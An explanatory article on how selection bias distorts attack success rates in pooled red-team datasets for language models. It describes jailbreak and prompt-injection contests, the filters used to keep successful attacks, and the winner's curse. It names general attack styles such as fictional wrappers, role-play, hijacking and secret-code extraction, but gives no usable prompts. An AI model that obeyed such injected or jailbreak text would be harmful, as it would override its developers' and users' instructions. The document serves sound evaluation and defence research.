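# Selection bias in pooled red-team datasets

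## Red-team datasets and why they are pooled

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan et al., 2026) traces the practice to military war-gaming, where a "red team" played the enemy. It then spread to cybersecurity, where red teams simulate break-ins. With large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the attack usually consists of text alone. A red-teamer writes prompts that try to make the model produce something it should refuse or obey an instruction it should ignore. Researchers collect these prompts in red-team datasets, publish them, and run them on other models.

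A pooled corpus is a dataset that merges attacks from several earlier datasets. Many of those datasets include only attacks that worked on a particular model. This can cause selection bias, which is error that arises when an item's chance of inclusion depends on its outcome or on causes of its outcome. A success rate measured on a pooled corpus therefore reflects both the weakness of the model under test and the way the attacks were collected and pooled.

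### From a record to a success rate

A full record of an attack starts with a goal, which is what the attacker wants, such as help building a phishing website. The attack itself is the specific input the attacker writes to achieve that goal. It may be the bare request, or the request wrapped in a fictional scene, translated into another language, or followed by a string of odd characters. The record also names the source model, the model on which someone developed the attack or whose response led someone to keep it. It ends with that model's response and a judgement of whether the response counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a simple rule (such as a search for stock refusal phrases) or another model.

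Published red-team datasets vary in how much they record about each prompt. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues compare AdvBench, a widely reused 2023 set of 500 adversarial strings, with BeaverTails, a 2023 set of 30,207 question-answer pairs. A record in *RTPB2026* (2026), a newer corpus of attack prompts, includes a list of models, the prompt's web address or internal origin, and the time it was logged.

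An attempt is one run of one attack on one model, whether it works or not. The model under evaluation is the target model. Researchers call an attack direct when the target model is also the source model, and a transfer attack when the two differ.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the usual summary of many attempts, and its name is slightly misleading. It can mean the share of attempts that the judge counts as successes, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that in published work it normally means the share of goals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the common version as

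ASR = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one attempt t ≤ K],

where n is the number of goals, qᵢ is a goal, yᵢₜ is the response to attempt t on that goal, J is the judge, and K is the largest number of attempts allowed. The term in square brackets counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Suppose a tester has 100 goals and makes ten attempts on each. If the judge passes 60 of the 1,000 responses, and these fall on 40 different goals, the ASR is 6% by attempt and 40% by goal. Both figures are correct.

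The goal-level figure depends heavily on the number of attempts. If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 attempts raise this chance to about 60%, though no single attempt is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison whose result depended on this. One attack method had scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31 on the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, but the first was allowed 392 responses per goal to find a success and the second only one. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter version, they sampled 50 responses to each of a different set of 160 requests, using the original wording and a high randomness setting. This alone gave an ASR of 0.83. In an earlier study, the best of 17 elaborate methods had reached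 0.88 on the same model, under a similar but not identical judge.

The ranking of two methods can also change. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method that rewrites the request and one that hides it in nested fiction. On the Vicuna model, the rewriting method led by 32 percentage points under the original settings but trailed by 50 when both were limited to five candidate responses per goal. (The change also cut the number of separate searches the rewriting method could run, so the response limit may not explain the whole reversal.) An ASR should therefore be reported with its unit and number of attempts, and with its judge, because definitions of success also differ between datasets.

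### The supply of datasets and the reasons for merging them

*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 open text datasets for evaluating or improving LLM safety, all first published between June 2018 and December 2024. Only nine date from 2020 or earlier, while 43 appeared in 2023 and 59 in 2024. The review covers far more than red teaming. It includes 33 datasets on social bias and 23 on moral and social values, along with 53 that cover several aspects of safety, 25 that cover a single aspect, and 10 with specialised purposes, including prompts from public hacking competitions. Thirteen of the datasets published since August 2023 were built specifically to get unsafe responses from models with safety training.

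The datasets differ in size by more than five orders of magnitude. The smallest has 40 prompts, which its authors wrote by hand, and the largest has 21.5 million, which a program generated from survey answers. Forty-two datasets have at most a thousand entries and 21 have at least a hundred thousand. English is the only language in 113 of the 144. Röttger's *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, the online catalogue that accompanies the review, had grown to 149 datasets by 4 April 2025. The number must be higher now, because new collections have continued to appear, such as *RTPB2026*, which dates from May 2026 and combines prompts from public repositories and forums with others that its compilers wrote themselves.

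Reuse has grown faster than the number of new datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that 10 of the 43 datasets from 2023 took some or all of their entries from older datasets, compared with 34 of the 59 from 2024. A dataset that looks like a single source may therefore already be a pool. For example, according to their catalogue, JailbreakBench, a benchmark of 100 harmful requests, combines entries from AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with some handwritten ones.

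People merge datasets partly for practical reasons. Ten of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed reused existing data. Two said that little else was available at the time, and another wanted a fair comparison with earlier papers. Interviewees also complained that single datasets repeat themselves. One said that most of the harmful actions in BeaverTails were rewordings of one another, and another made a similar complaint about AdvBench. Merging datasets seems to solve this problem. *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability* (2026) trained a prompt classifier on several public datasets, with the stated aim of covering a wide variety of formulations.

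*UnifiedBench* (Sá, Senna and colleagues, 2026) pooled datasets for a different reason. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench sort their prompts into incompatible categories, so nobody could compare a model's weakness in one category across the three. *UnifiedBench* put 810 prompts from all three under a single scheme of seven categories. This solves the labelling problem, but whether the prompts represent anything beyond themselves depends on what the user wants to learn.

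### Three uses, three populations

Someone with a pooled corpus may want to know how vulnerable one model is. A single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a success rate describes how often attacks from some population succeed, and that population has to be relevant to the model's use. For a deployed chatbot, it might be the harmful requests and disguises that users actually send, including those that fail. For a developer worried about a determined expert, it might be everything that expert could produce in a week. The same model can have very different success rates on these two populations, and each rate can be correct for its own population.

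A second use is ranking models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), for example, seven models have 250 results each, and 14 of the 21 possible pairs differ at the 5% significance level, with no correction for multiple comparisons. A ranking can still be valid when the corpus is harder than real life, provided it is harder for every model in the same way. The models must be compared on a common population that does not favour any of them, and including attacks developed on one of the models clearly threatens that.

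The mix of attacks can also affect how large a gap appears between models. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) regresses attack success on the model, the type of prompt and several other factors. Its coefficients imply that the odds of a successful attack on Qwen VL Plus are about 34 times those on GPT-4o with multimodal prompts, but about 1.15 times with text-only prompts. The gap between the two models would therefore be wide in a corpus of mostly multimodal prompts and almost absent in one of mostly text-only prompts.

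The third use is to train or test a defence, such as a classifier that screens prompts before they reach the model. Training requires a wide range of attacks, plus many harmless prompts so that the classifier does not learn to block everything. Pooling is normal practice here. The training corpus in *Semalith v1.4* (2026), for example, has 76,204 rows from 49 public sources. Realistic proportions of attacks matter less for training. Testing has stricter requirements, because a defence will face attacks from people who contributed to none of the 49 sources.

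In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) pooled 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples and trained detectors on the internal activations of LLMs. He evaluated them by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen malicious prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. The detector on Llama 3.1 8B reached an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, but only 0.912 when he tested on each dataset after leaving it out of training. Across four models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. Part of the explanation is that several of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a detector could do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. The relevant test of a defence is how it handles attacks from new sources, which a random split of a pooled corpus does not include.

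### The estimand

Statisticians call the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to estimate the estimand. For an ASR, the estimand has to include the population of attacks to which the rate refers. Chouldechova and colleagues supply a way to write it down, which they call a probabilistic threat model. It has the form M = (s, D, C):

- s is the success criterion. It takes a goal and a response and gives 1 if the response really is the undesirable behaviour in question, and 0 if it is not.
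- D is a probability distribution over goals. It fixes which harmful requests count and how much weight each one has.
- C is the set of conditions: the attacker's resources, information and constraints, including whether the attacker can work on the target model directly or must transfer attacks from another.

Together with a rule for combining attempts, these three determine α, the attack success probability. For a single attempt with the bare request on a model L, α is the probability that s(L(P); P) = 1 for a goal P drawn at random from D. For K attempts, it is the probability that at least one of the K responses meets the criterion. The ASR is only an estimate of α because it uses a finite list of goals in place of D and a fallible judge in place of s.

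The same paper uses a clinical example to show why the distinction matters. If 65% of patients on a new treatment survive three years, against 40% on the old one, doctors will want to draw conclusions about patients outside the trial. They would reject a comparison of two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on the other, however large the samples, because the two numbers estimate different things. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of ASRs often have this fault, and that standard confidence intervals don't correct it because they account only for chance variation.

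A dataset of ready-made attacks needs a small extension of this scheme. D covers goals, and the attacks enter through the attacker's method and conditions. In a pooled corpus the texts already exist, so the distribution has to cover pairs of goal and attack: which disguises, for which goals, in what proportions. Merging files does not produce such a distribution. If dataset j contributes nⱼ attacks out of N, and the target model's success rate on that dataset is rⱼ, the pooled rate by attack is

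r = Σⱼ (nⱼ/N) rⱼ.

A pooled success rate weights each dataset by the number of attacks it contains. If one dataset has 500 attacks, of which 10% succeed, and another has 100, of which 70% succeed, the pooled rate is 20%. If the second team then uses templates to turn its 100 attacks into 2,000 variants that succeed equally often, the pooled rate rises to 58%, even though neither the model nor the threat to it has changed. This is a mild example given the range of dataset sizes in the SafetyPrompts review.

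If the pooled corpus is treated as the whole population, the attack success rate (ASR) correctly describes how one model did on one list of prompts. But people who cite the figure nearly always mean something wider, which requires choosing the weights deliberately. The weights could come from logs of real use, from a decision to count every category of harm equally, or from a description of a particular attacker and budget. Each of these choices is open to argument, but letting the size of each dataset set the weights is also a choice, and it is hard to defend.

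### The comparison with meta-analysis

Medical researchers have for decades used meta-analysis, which statistically combines findings from several studies. Pooling red-team datasets is similar enough for the comparison to be useful. A dataset corresponds to a study, an attack to a participant, the target model to the treatment, and success to the outcome. Several problems with pooled datasets have counterparts in medicine, such as studies that disagree and studies that are never published, and medical researchers have established methods for handling them.

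Meta-analyses, like red-team corpora, often lack a defined population. In *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis*, Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues (2019) observe that most meta-analyses do not specify a target population, and that they weight trials by the precision of the estimates rather than by relevance to the patients of interest. They cite a pooled analysis of 11 trials of ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drug, in chronic kidney disease. Seven of the trials enrolled no African Americans, so the pooled result was of limited use for African American patients, in whom the disease tends to have a different cause. In *A Two‐Stage Method for Extending Inferences From a Collection of Trials*, Schnitzler and Kaizar (2025) add that when the effect varies between studies, the traditional pooled estimate often has no causal interpretation in any population. Meta-analytic methods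 alone will therefore not give a red-team corpus a defined population.

Attacks differ from patients in a clinical trial in two ways. First, patients exist before a trial recruits them, whereas an adversary writes an attack to defeat a model, often with a model at hand and revising until something works. There is no register of all possible attacks to sample from, and the population changes as attackers learn. One practitioner told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that nobody can call such a dataset representative, because the thing it should represent is "kind of a moving target". Second, one successful prompt can have hundreds of near-copies, so a count of attacks may greatly overstate the amount of independent evidence.

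Red-teaming also differs from a medical trial in that one attack can be run on many models. A patient in an ordinary trial receives one treatment, and nobody observes what the other would have done. A tester can send the same attack to every model, as often as the budget allows, and compare the results directly, which is an advantage for ranking. But results from different models are not independent, because an effective attack tends to succeed more often on all of them. In the regression in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, the variance between prompts was 3.67 on the log-odds scale, against 0.43 between participants, so a prompt one standard deviation above average had nearly seven times the average odds of success. An analysis that ignores this dependence will misestimate the uncertainty of its results. Datasets also borrow from each other, which complicates pooling. AdvBench and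 JailbreakBench share some requests, as if two trials had enrolled some of the same patients and reported them separately.

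## How attacks are chosen for a dataset

Most attacks that people write against language models never reach the datasets that others reuse. Attackers decide which models to target, which attacks to repeat and which results to submit. The compilers of a dataset then usually apply a success filter, a rule that keeps attacks that worked on one or more source models. The attackers' decisions also depend on how well the attacks work, so a dataset can be heavily selected before its compilers remove anything.

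The best records of how attacks are chosen come from public prompt injection contests. In a prompt injection, text from an outsider overrides the instructions a developer or user gave the model. A direct injection is entered in the chat, while an indirect one is placed in something the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

### What attackers choose to try

Almost 2,000 people took part in the Agent Red Teaming challenge of March and April 2025, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). They made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents, which are models that can act through tools, for example by sending email. A later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, had 464 participants (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Two other teams used games. In one, 947 players attacked ten simulated applications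 (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025, *Breaking Agent Backbones*). In the other, players broke into one another's imaginary bank accounts (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023, *Tensor Trust*).

Once an attack works, the attacker often moves on. The game that Bazinska and colleagues ran encouraged this, because a score above 75 out of 100 opened the next level. Stopping at the first success gives hard scenarios a larger share of the recorded attempts. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on an easy scenario and 2% of the time on a hard one. An attacker who works on each until one attack succeeds will need, on average, 2 attempts for the easy scenario and 50 for the hard one. The full record then has 2 successes in 52 attempts, or about 4%, although the average of the two success rates is 26%. A list of only the successes has one attack from each scenario and doesn't show that the hard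 one took 25 times as many attempts.

Prizes also influence what people try. The Agent Red Teaming challenge offered $171,800, with rewards for the number of successes, for speed and for being the first to break a target. Someone paid for each success has good reason to reuse an attack that works and to look for where it works most often, while a prize for a first break draws effort towards unbeaten targets. Toyer and colleagues saw the effect of such incentives soon after their game opened, when players at the top of the leaderboard were reusing attacks on low-ranked accounts with weak defences. They responded by restricting attacks on lower-ranked accounts, for example by banning vowels, so some attacks in the dataset may look strange only because of a rule of the game.

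Attackers reuse attacks that work. Players of Tensor Trust studied the attacks that had beaten their own accounts and borrowed the useful parts. Over nine weeks, the most popular approach changed from simple requests to a particular role-play, and then to a rare piece of text that the game's model handled badly. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks, all written by one participant, that differed only slightly from one another and covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The team had removed only exact copies used on the same model and scenario, so changing one character was enough to keep a copy in the dataset.

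Participants also chose which attempts to submit for judging. In the Arena, they could read the model's response before deciding, and they submitted only 67,634 of 271,588 attempts. The published success rates count the other three-quarters as failures, though nobody judged them. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the submitted ones.

When success brings a reward, attackers can learn to fool the judge without achieving the goal. For this reason, Bazinska and colleagues avoided using a language model to score their game and mostly compared the output with the text the attacker was supposed to obtain. The Agent Red Teaming challenge used automated judges and allowed appeals to human experts. Participants had reason to appeal only when an attack was rejected, so appeals probably corrected mistaken rejections but not mistaken successes.

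### Safeguards and late arrivals

Both contests hid the names of the models. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participant a different set of false names and listed the models alphabetically by those names, which made the default choice effectively random. Hiding the names kept participants from choosing a model by its reputation, but they could still notice, after a few dozen attempts, which model was easiest to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most vulnerable model, received 19,600 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust, received 12,000. This difference is consistent with some participants choosing easier targets, though it could have other causes.

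Dziemian and colleagues argue that uneven effort does not explain the differences in robustness. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the team found no clear correlation between that number and the attack success rate. But the number of attackers is a crude measure of effort here, because the 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. A model could look weaker than others if two or three of the best attackers targeted it, even if it had no more attackers in total.

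Random assignment is a stronger safeguard. Bazinska and colleagues randomly assigned each player in their game one of seven models for the whole game, so players could not seek out a weak one. With about 135 players per model, skill should be roughly balanced at the start. The balance does not last, because only players who beat the lower levels can attack the higher ones, and more players beat them on a weak model. Random assignment also cannot equalise the number of successful attacks, which is still higher for a weak model.

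Timing is harder to control. OpenAI's o3 joined the Agent Red Teaming challenge late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the attack success rate against it. By then participants had tested their ideas on other models and could begin with the best ones. Models present from the start also faced the clumsy early attempts, which lowered their average. The same problem arose in the Arena, where GPT-5.1 joined at the start of the second main wave. In both cases, the attacks that succeeded on the late model come from a later stage of the contest, when participants were more experienced, so differences between source models partly reflect when the attacks were made.

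### Keeping every attempt, or every success on one model

Filters differ in how many outcomes they use and how strict they are. Let yᵢₘ be 1 if attack i succeeds on model m and 0 if it fails. The weakest rule ignores y and keeps everything. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the best-known early example, released about 40,000 attacks on models with up to 52 billion parameters, including the failures. Toyer and colleagues also released their raw data, which contains 126,808 attacks with timestamps and player IDs, so others can trace how each player went from failure to success. Such datasets still reflect the attackers' choices, but because they include failures, users can calculate success rates and apply whatever filter they like.

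The next rule keeps an attack if yᵢₛ = 1, where s is its source model. The early stages of the Tensor Trust benchmark are a clear example, because the game ran on a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Toyer and colleagues looked for two kinds of attack:

- Hijacking attacks make the model grant access without the secret code. The team kept those that had worked on at least one account, provided that players had used them on more than one. This left 1,586.
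- Extraction attacks make the model reveal the code. The team kept an attack if the code appeared in the response, or if the attacker entered the correct code immediately afterwards. This left 2,326.

All 3,912 candidates had therefore worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, and any attack that failed on it was excluded, even if it would have worked on a different model. The team then tested attacks from this set on other models, and many of them worked there too. A further filter for the final benchmark involved other models, so only the list of candidates depends on GPT-3.5 Turbo alone.

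The Arena team released a set of 95 attacks chosen by a more unusual rule. Each attack had succeeded on Alibaba's Qwen model and failed on every closed model in the test. The set's success rate on those closed models should be near zero, because the team selected attacks that had failed there.

### Sampling the successes

If a dataset includes every successful attack, most may come from the weakest model and the easiest scenario. Dataset compilers can reduce this imbalance by including at most c attacks from each model-scenario pair. If a pair has n successes and the compilers sample from them at random, each successful attack has a probability of min(1, c/n) of being included. With a cap of nine, an attack from a pair with nine successes is certain to be included, while one from a pair with 90 has a one-in-ten chance.

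The Arena benchmark uses a cap of nine and keeps 2,679 of the 8,648 successful attacks. These include 344 that worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 44 that worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The models' success rates and numbers of attempts imply about 1,670 successful attacks on Gemini and 60 on Opus, so the benchmark keeps roughly a fifth of the former and seven-tenths of the latter. These shares are approximate because the published success rates leave out four pilot scenarios. The cap reduced the imbalance between the two models from about 28 to 1 to about 8 to 1, but the more vulnerable models still supply most of the benchmark.

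The Agent Red Teaming benchmark draws more evenly from its source models. Its compilers first applied a stricter automated judge to the more than 60,000 successful attacks, then sampled up to five for each pair of model and scenario. With 22 models and 44 scenarios, the cap allows at most 4,840 attacks, and the benchmark has 4,700, so most pairs must have reached the cap. Even if one model accounted for the entire shortfall, it would still have 80 attacks out of a possible 220. This gives strong and weak source models similar weight, which is useful for studying how attacks on each model behave, but it does not reproduce the mix of successes in the contest, where easy targets produced many more.

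### Requiring success on several models

A stricter filter keeps an attack only if it works on at least k models (Σₘ yᵢₘ ≥ k). Toyer and colleagues used this filter for their final benchmark. They paired the 3,912 candidates at random with good defences and kept the pairs in which the attack succeeded on at least two of GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude Instant 1.2 and PaLM 2. They then removed unsuitable pairs by hand, which left 775 hijacking and 569 extraction samples. An attack could pass this filter without succeeding on GPT-3.5 Turbo, but every attack had already succeeded on that model in the game.

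Other compilers rank the attacks and keep the top of the list. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *JailBreakV*, generated 89,940 attacks using eight language models and ran each attack on all eight. Llama Guard, a judge model, marked the responses. The team kept the 5,000 attacks that broke the most models and paired them with images to test multimodal models, which accept pictures as well as text. Some of these multimodal models were built on language models from the original eight. LLaVA-1.5-7B uses Vicuna-7B to process text, and Bunny-v1 uses Phi-2.

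Ranking can also leave a dataset with little variety. Luo and colleagues report success rates for each type of attack and for all types together. These rates imply that more than 90% of the 5,000 attacks are templates, which combine a harmful request with ready-made text. The rest are based on persuasion or unusual reasoning.

Bazinska and colleagues used the most selective rule of this group for their benchmark, b3. Players produced 194,331 unique attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded by scoring above 75. The team reran every successful attack on the seven models in the game and averaged its scores across models and repetitions. They kept the seven best attacks for each of the three levels in each of ten applications, or 210 in total. The scores of these attacks averaged 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.18 for the weaker attacks that the team made public.

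Averaging across models favours attacks that work on many of them. An attack that always succeeds on one model and never on the other six averages 0.14, while one that succeeds half the time on all seven averages 0.5. b3 would rank the second attack higher, even though the first reveals a complete failure of one model. A capped sample could include either. Bazinska and colleagues tested other ways of choosing the attacks, including taking an equal number from each source model, and found that the ranking of models changed little.

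Automated generation makes this kind of ranking easier. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) starts with a pool of candidate prompts and scores them on a set of development models. It reserves one place in the benchmark for each harmful goal, fills the rest in descending order of score, and then tests other models on the result. Without the reserved places, the ranking could drop every prompt for a difficult goal. The quota for each level and application in b3 has a similar purpose.

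| Dataset | Source models | Attempts or attacks | Successes | Kept | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* | Models up to 52 billion parameters | About 40,000 attacks | Not needed for inclusion | All | No success filter |
| Tensor Trust (Toyer and colleagues) | GPT-3.5 Turbo, then three models | 126,808 attacks | 3,912 candidates | 1,344 pairs of attack and defence | Success on the game's model, then on at least two of three |
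| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena (Dziemian and colleagues) | 13 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | 2,679 | Up to nine successes per model and scenario |
| Agent Red Teaming (*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*) | 22 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 60,000 | 4,700 | Stricter judge, then up to five per model and scenario |
| JailBreakV text attacks (Luo and colleagues) | 8 | 89,940 attacks, each run on all eight | Counted for each attack, from 0 to 8 | 5,000 | Most models broken |
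| b3 (Bazinska and colleagues) | 7 | 194,331 unique attacks | 10,935 | 210 | Seven highest average scores per level and application |

The share of attacks kept is a poor guide to the strength of a filter. Luo and colleagues kept about one attack in 18 for JailBreakV and the Arena team kept about one attempt in 100, but only JailBreakV's rule explicitly favours attacks that work on many models. The Arena's share is low mainly because participants failed so often. Someone who merges the two datasets needs to know the rule used for each, because they cannot infer it from the numbers of attacks before and after filtering.

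### Selecting methods and goals

Compilers can also select by success before they create the final attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) took published methods for getting past a model's safeguards and tested each with a range of settings, using about 15 development prompts and three models. They kept the settings with the highest success rates and used them to turn a separate set of 264 harmful requests into attacks. The final attacks did not have to succeed on any model, so the benchmark includes failures, but every attack uses settings chosen for their high success rates.

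The 264 requests were also filtered. Maple and colleagues started with about 12,000 and tested them on 12 systems. They kept only requests that drew at least two unsafe responses, as evidence that the request could cause harm, and ranked these by the number of systems that had responded safely. From the top 75 in each of 11 categories, two reviewers chose 24 that were clear and easy to rewrite. Most systems therefore handle the chosen requests safely, but a few do not. This suits a benchmark that measures how much an attack weakens a model's usual behaviour, but it makes the requests an atypical sample of harmful requests, even before anyone disguises them.

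Maple and colleagues also had a rule that no model used to build the attacks or choose their settings could be tested in the benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B was tested despite this rule, although it had helped to generate one of the 11 attacks in the analysis and was one of the three models used to choose settings. The team noticed the overlap after running the tests and kept the results. They calculated that if R is the model's rate of unsafe responses under attack, leaving out the affected attack could lower R by at most (1 − R)/10. For a model with a rate of 40%, that would be 6 percentage points. This limit is correct for the attack Qwen helped to generate, but it doesn't cover the choice of settings, which involved Qwen for the other attacks as well and could have raised its rate on all of them.

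## What filtering on success does to the measured rate

Filtering on success usually raises a dataset's measured attack success rate, even if the compilers apply the filter correctly and the judge makes no errors. The increase is often largest on the source model, but it also occurs on models that weren't used for filtering. Its size depends on how much the attacks vary in strength and on whether attacks that work on one model tend to work on others.

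Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same attack can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Each attack has a probability of success, pₛ on the source model and pₜ on the target model. Let mₛ and mₜ be the averages of these probabilities over all attacks in the population, including the useless ones that nobody would publish. An evaluator who wants to know how often attacks from this population succeed on the target model needs to estimate mₜ.

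### The covariance formula

Suppose the compilers try each attack once on the source model and keep the attacks that succeed. An attack with pₛ = 0.8 is then twice as likely to enter the dataset as one with pₛ = 0.4. Suppose also that attempts are independent given the attack, so the result of an attack's attempt on the source model does not change its chance of success on the target model. The probability that an attack passes the filter and then succeeds on the target model is pₛpₜ. The filter keeps a share mₛ of all attacks, so the expected rate on the target model is E[pₛpₜ] / mₛ.

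The covariance of two quantities measures whether they tend to be high together. Here it equals E[pₛpₜ] − mₛmₜ, and substituting it gives

expected rate on the target model = mₜ + Cov(pₛ, pₜ) / mₛ.

For a rerun on the source model, pₛ takes the place of pₜ. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, so

expected rate on the source model = mₛ + Var(pₛ) / mₛ.

This filter cannot lower the expected rate on the source model, because a variance is never negative. It can lower the expected rate on another model if the covariance is negative, but for attacks on language models the covariance is probably positive in most cases, because many models share weaknesses. *CounterSteer* (2026), a paper on defending models against prompt injection, took attacks that people had written against other models and replayed them on two unrelated models. Sixty-two attacks succeeded on both, while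 about eight would have if successes were independent. Filtering that collection by success on one of the two models would raise the expected rate on the other to nearly eight times its unfiltered rate.

### Two models with the same true rate

An example with 1,000 attacks and two models, A and B, shows what the formula implies.

| Attacks | Number | Success probability on A | Success probability on B | Expected number that pass one attempt on A |
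|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work only on A | 50 | 0.8 | 0 | 40 |
| Work only on B | 50 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Work on both | 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 20 |
| Work on neither | 850 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Trying every attack once would produce 60 successes on either model, so both have a true rate of 6%. Filtering on A leaves about 60 attacks. Running them again produces 40 × 0.8 + 20 × 0.4 = 40 successes on A, a rate of 66.7%, and 20 × 0.4 = 8 successes on B, a rate of 13.3%. The formula gives the same rates. Var(pₛ) is 0.0364 and Cov(pₛ, pₜ) is 0.0044, and dividing each by the true rate of 0.06 gives increases of 60.7 points for A and 7.3 points for B.

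Both measured rates are too high. A's is 11 times its true rate, and B's is more than double its true rate, although nobody used B to choose the attacks. Attacks that work on both models were 5% of the original 1,000 but are a third of the dataset. Anyone who ranked the models on this dataset would conclude that A is five times as vulnerable as B, and filtering on B would have led to the opposite conclusion.

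Filtering can raise the target model's measured rate by more percentage points than the source model's. If every attack is twice as likely to succeed on the target model as on the source model, the covariance between the two models' success probabilities is twice the variance of the source model's. The filter then adds twice as many points to the target model's rate, and both rates rise in the same proportion. This could happen when compilers filter on a well-defended model and evaluators test a weaker one with similar faults.

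Leaving the source model out of the ranking helps, but the filter can still bias the comparison among the remaining models. Suppose models C and D also have true rates of 6%. Each attack is as likely to succeed on C as on A, while D's weaknesses are unrelated to A's. On the dataset filtered on A, C's measured rate is 66.7% and D's is 6%. Real models will rarely differ this much in how closely they resemble the source, but some of the multimodal models tested on JailBreakV had this kind of disadvantage because they use its source models to process text.

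### Stricter, looser and combined filters

The same reasoning applies to any filter. If w is the probability that a rule keeps a given attack, the expected rate on a model whose success probabilities p have mean m is m + Cov(w, p) / E[w]. If the rule requires one success in one attempt, w equals pₛ. Other rules produce very different results from the same 1,000 attacks.

| Rule for keeping an attack | Expected number kept | Rate on A when rerun | Rate on B when rerun |
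|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1,000 | 6% | 6% |
| Success in one attempt on A | 60 | 66.7% | 13.3% |
| At least one success in ten attempts on A | 100 | 60.1% | 19.9% |
| Success in two attempts out of two on A | 40 | 72.0% | 8.0% |
| Success in three attempts out of three on A | 29 | 75.6% | 4.4% |
| Success on A and failure on B, one attempt each | 52 | 70.8% | 9.2% |
| Success on both, one attempt each | 8 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
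| Success on either, one attempt each | 112 | 40.0% | 40.0% |

Requiring three successes in a row on A pushes B's measured rate below its true rate. In this example, the most reliable attacks on A never work on B, so the requirement removes the attacks that work on both models. Allowing ten attempts has the opposite effect, because nearly all of the shared attacks eventually succeed on A. The number of attempts attackers make therefore changes the dataset, even when the attacks and the filter are the same.

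The last two rules give identical rates from datasets of 8 and 112 attacks, so an evaluator cannot tell from the rates which rule was used.

Under the rule that requires failure on B, B's rate is 0% at selection but 9.2% on rerun, which is above the true rate. Some attacks that could have beaten B failed by chance, and requiring success on A had already increased their share of the dataset. The Arena's public set of 95 attacks comes from a similar rule, with Qwen in place of A and the closed models in place of B, so a few of them may well succeed on a closed model if someone tries again.

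### The winner's curse

If a filter requires one success in one attempt, every attack that passes has a measured success rate of 100%. In the example, A's rate is 100% at selection and 66.7% on rerun, although neither the model nor the attacks have changed. This is the winner's curse, in which items chosen for a high noisy score tend to score lower when measured again. It is a form of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones.

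The expected drop is E[pₛ(1 − pₛ)] / mₛ, which is 0.02 / 0.06, or 33.3 points, in the example. It depends on how unpredictable individual attacks are, because pₛ(1 − pₛ) is largest for an attack that succeeds half the time and zero for one that always or never succeeds. The measured rate falls from 100% to 80% for attacks that work only on A and to 40% for attacks that work on both models, but the two groups look the same in a record of single successes.

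Another way to write the rerun rate shows how luck and real strength divide the result. Let ρ be Var(pₛ) / [mₛ(1 − mₛ)], the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from lasting differences between attacks. Then the expected rerun rate on the source model is

ρ × 100% + (1 − ρ) × mₛ.

In the example ρ is 0.645, so the rerun rate lies about two-thirds of the way from the true rate of 6% to the 100% rate at selection. If all attacks were equally strong, ρ would be 0 and the rerun rate would return to 6%. If every attack either always or never worked on A, ρ would be 1 and the rerun rate would stay at 100%. A dataset may therefore overstate its source model's vulnerability more when its attacks keep working on that model than when they often fail on rerun.

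When Dziemian and colleagues reran the Arena benchmark, many of its attacks failed on models they had succeeded against during the contest. Someone unaware of the winner's curse could mistake these failures for an improvement in the models.

Geneticists have studied the winner's curse closely because they select findings on a much larger scale. A genome-wide association study can test a million or more genetic variants for a link with a trait, such as height or a disease, and reports those that pass a strict threshold. *Statistical correction of the Winner's Curse explains replication variability in quantitative trait genome-wide association studies* (2017) says that selecting effects this way systematically overestimates them. Variants whose effects chance has exaggerated are more likely to pass, so later studies confirm fewer than expected and the field looks less reliable than it is.

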